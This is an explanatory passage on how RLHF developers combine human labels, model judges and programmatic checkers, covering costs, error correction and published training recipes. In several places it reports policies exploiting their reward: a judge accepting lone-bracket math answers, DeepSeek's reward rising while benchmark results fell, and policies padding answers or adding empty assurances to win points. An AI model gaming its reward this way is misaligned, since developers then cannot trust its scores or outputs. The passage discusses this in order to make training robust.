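A simple plan is to pay for human labels where they add the most correct labels for the money. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a leading model at less than a cent. The following estimates assume one dollar for a human label and one cent for a model label, and use the Skywork test's agreement rates for people without tools and models alone. On subjective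 pairs, replacing a model with a person costs an extra 99 cents and raises the chance of a correct label by 0.13, so each additional correct label costs about $7.60. On objective pairs, the chance rises by only 0.06, so each additional correct label costs $16.50.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, made such decisions from the features of each prompt. They had human and model labels for MultiPref, the dataset that Jha later used. They trained reward models on many mixtures of the two kinds of label and fitted a second model to predict the resulting score from the kinds of prompts people had labelled. They then searched for the mixture with the highest predicted score. The chosen mixtures beat labels from either source alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, gained most from human labels. But the researchers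 chose the mixtures to raise RewardBench scores, and Liu and colleagues found that once reward models score above about 80 on that benchmark, further gains often don't carry over to other benchmarks.

A later method, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), looks for labels that are probably wrong. A language model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, and a gap near zero or below means that it doesn't. The method automatically flips the labels with the most negative gaps, and people relabel other pairs from the low end. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the model labels that seem reliable, and the process repeats. On a public dialogue dataset and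 a set of Reddit summaries, the paper reports matching the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

This method finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest, and these may not be the wrong ones. Suppose the labelling model nearly always prefers the longer answer. The reward model learns this preference, so a wrong label in favour of a long answer gets a large positive gap and looks safe. A correct label in favour of a short answer looks suspicious, and the method flips it if its gap is negative enough. Xu and colleagues have people check less than 0.1% of the data, sampled from the labels that look safe. This check would reveal whether the labelling model was mostly wrong on those labels, but it could miss a bias that affects one pair in ten.

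The Skywork method avoids some of this by using human labels to find the errors. The current reward model predicts the winner of each gold pair, and $p$ is the probability it gives to the answer that people preferred. A program then fetches $k$ similar unlabelled pairs for the language models to label:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

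A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong adds eight new pairs, a pair with $p = 0.6$ adds four, and a pair with $p = 0.9$ adds one. If the reward model consistently overrates long answers, it will fail on gold pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, and the new labels will concentrate on similar pairs.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Statisticians can correct an estimate from a biased source without finding the source's individual mistakes. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, which people have also labelled, the judge prefers it in 72% and people in 60%. The judge overstates the preference by 12 points on those pairs, so the developer subtracts 12 points from 70% to get a corrected estimate of 58%.

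The correction removes the bias, but its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 610 human labels. If they disagree on 14%, it is about as precise as one from 880. So the 10,000 model labels add little precision to the 500 human ones unless the judge is already good.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the DPO loss. With $\ell$ for the loss on one pair, $\hat z$ for the judge's label and $z$ for the human one, the policy minimises

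$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

The first sum runs over $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled. The second runs over $n$ pairs labelled by both the judge and people, and estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss. If a different model wrote the answers in those $n$ pairs, the weight $w_i$ gives more influence to the pairs that resemble those in the first sum. In the theory, the part of the error that comes from the human sample is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep this part of the error the same.

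In one test, a small model with 125 million parameters learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. A sentiment classifier compared the trained policies' reviews with those of the starting model:

| Training | Reviews more positive than the starting model's |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | 83.9% |
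| Corrected DPO | 93.3% |
| Ordinary DPO with every label correct | 96.1% |

Random flips don't favour any kind of answer, so these labels were noisy rather than biased, despite the paper's title. The "human" labels came from GPT-4o-mini. The comparison also doesn't include a run trained on only the correct fifth of the labels, so the corrected method may have done well mainly because it relies on the correct labels more than ordinary DPO does.

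A limit that matters more in practice is that Xia and colleagues assume any answer the policy might write had a reasonable chance of appearing among the pairs that people labelled. A policy that exploits a judge breaks this assumption. Nobody collecting human labels for mathematics would have included answers that consist of a single bracket, so the human sample couldn't have revealed that Huang and colleagues' judge accepted them. Developers would have to keep collecting human labels on the current policy's answers. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction matched or beat full human labelling for models that generate images, but it doesn't cover language models.

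### Checking first and judging what is left

Programs can do some of the work of both people and language model judges. Liu, Shi and Sun regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human labels, because a checker usually captures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. A developer can divide the work between prompts, sending equations to a checker and letters of condolence to a judge, or within a single prompt.

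The prompt about 16/64 asked for the lowest terms and valid working. A program can compare the result with 1/4, and a judge can then read the working of the answers that pass. Let $a$ and $b$ be the program's false positive and false negative rates. Among the answers that pass the program, let the judge accept a share $u$ of the bad ones and reject a share $v$ of the good ones. If an answer has to satisfy both, the combined rates are

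$$\text{false positives} = a\,u, \qquad \text{false negatives} = b + (1-b)\,v$$

If the program passes 30% of bad answers and rejects 5% of good ones, and the judge has $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.1$, the combination accepts 6% of bad answers and rejects 14.5% of good ones. Having a judge review a checker's rejections has the opposite effect.

Requiring both the checker and the judge to approve a response is safer when the policy might exploit the judge. A response that fools the judge is not rewarded unless its result is also right, and one consisting of a lone bracket would never reach the judge. However, the checker will still reject some correct answers. Adding the two scores instead of requiring both approvals gives less protection, because a high score for the working can partly make up for a wrong result.

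### What a budget buys

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to label a million pairs. A human label costs one dollar and a model label one cent. People work with tools and, in this example, always label correctly. Three quarters of the pairs are objective, as in the Skywork data. At the agreement rates in the Skywork test, a model alone would label 72% of the pairs correctly.

| Plan | Human labels | Pairs with a label | Wrong labels |
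|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Model only (costs $10,000) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 280,000 |
| Model, then people relabel random pairs | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 255,000 |
| Model, then people relabel suspicious pairs, 60% of them wrong | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 226,000 |
| Model, with human labels used to train a filter for the rest | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 127,000 |

A human label that replaces a model label corrects at most one mistake. If a model mislabels 28% of pairs, relabelling 7% can therefore remove at most a quarter of the mistakes. Most of the improvement in *RLTHF* would then have to come from the automatic flips and from what the reward model learns from the human labels.

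The last row assumes a filter like Skywork's, in which two reward models, one trained only on gold labels and the other on model labels, are used to decide whether to keep or flip an existing label. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. The table uses 86% for every pair that people didn't label. This is optimistic because the real filter sets aside pairs on which the two models disagree.

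The number of human labels in the example is realistic. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. The paper's own plan for 50,000 dollars exceeds its budget, because it spends the whole sum on 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels and then adds several million more pairs at a cent each.

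A million labels with an eighth of them wrong are probably better than 100,000 correct ones if the mistakes are random, but perhaps not if most of the mistakes favour long answers. Skywork's results suggest caution about relying on volume, since 12 million uncurated pairs hardly improved its reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat a previous best model almost nine times its size.

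### Published recipes

*Tülu 3*, the 2024 recipe that gave RLVR its name, uses language model judges and programs in separate stages. After imitation training, GPT-4o scores several answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair. In the last stage, programs supply the rewards for mathematics and for instructions that code can check. Adding a reward model's score to the program's reward worked less well than using the program's reward alone.

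DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental precursor to R1, only on rule-based rewards for correct results and the right format. In its 2025 paper, DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models because the policy may exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process.

R1 had to be pleasant to use as well as correct, so DeepSeek brought back learned rewards for general requests. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared each pair of answers four times in random order. The developers kept only clear preferences and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. They trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 of these pairs and another for safety on answers marked safe or unsafe. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used these rewards only in the last 400 because it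 found that using them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them. In one run, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell. The 400-step limit gives the policy less time to find the reward models' weaknesses but doesn't remove them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead tried to keep the judge up to date when training Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Programs checked mathematics, logic puzzles and code. For complicated instructions, programs checked what they could and a judge assessed the rest, with a further check for false claims to have followed an instruction. For open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers in pairs under several rubrics. This resembles the self-rewarding loops of the previous section, but Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks where programs had established which answers were right.

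Unlike a fixed judge, this judge therefore gets regular outside corrections on the kind of answers the current policy writes. It is uncertain how much this helps with open-ended requests. Practice on mathematics can teach a judge to recognise a false step, but it is less obvious why it should make the judge better at assessing a condolence letter. Moonshot also relies on rules against particular tricks. One forbids opening with praise for the user, and another forbids sentences that explain why the answer is good, which are much like the empty assurances that Rentschler and Roberts's policy learned to write. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even where doubt is appropriate.

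Olmo 3 (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which also led *Tülu 3*, publishes its data and code as well as its methods. It trains its reasoning model on preference pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters writes the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected one, so no one has to compare the answers. Some of these labels must be wrong, since the small model will sometimes write the better answer, but the difference in size makes most of them right at almost no cost. In the reinforcement learning that follows, programs check mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a language model scores general conversation.

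These recipes use people mainly to write prompts, reference answers, tests and rubrics, and much less to compare individual answers.

### The sources side by side

The costs below are per label and exclude the work of preparing tests, reference answers and rubrics. The expert figures are for the attorneys in *JudgmentBench*.

| Source | Tasks it covers | Cost per label | Usual direction of error | As the policy improves | How to find the errors |
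|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Problems with a short final answer | Little computing time | Rejects good answers in an unexpected form | May reject more good answers, as their forms get more complicated | Rewrite reference answers; recheck rejected answers |
| Software tests | Code | Computing time to run the program | Weak tests accept faulty code; narrow tests reject correct code | The same gaps remain, and the policy may learn to use them | Add tests; review tasks that strong models keep failing |
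| Formal proof | Theorems in a formal language | Computing time to check the proof | Accepts valid proofs of a badly translated statement | The kernel stays equally reliable | Compare the statement with the intended theorem; look for contradictory assumptions |
| Experts | Professional work and other specialised questions | About $4 for a choice, $10 for a rubric score | Differ from one another; may favour length | Mistakes become harder to spot in the time allowed | Get a second label from someone who hasn't seen the first |
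| Hired annotators | Everyday requests | From $0.10 to more than $10 | Random slips; shortcuts such as looking for copied sentences | Wrong answers become more convincing | Repeat some comparisons; have experts check a sample |
| Judge with a rubric | Open-ended tasks with criteria that someone can list | One model call, or one for each criterion | Credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet; overlooks what the rubric omits | The policy adds material to collect points | Compare with experts on the current policy's answers, with and without the rubric |
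| Judge without a rubric | Almost any text | Less than $0.01 | Favours certain positions, lengths and styles | The policy may learn to exploit these preferences | Swap the order; collect new human labels; read the answers |
| The model's own judgement | Anything the model can attempt | Computing time for extra samples | Confirms the model's most common mistakes | Repeated training can entrench those mistakes | Check some prompts against outside answers |
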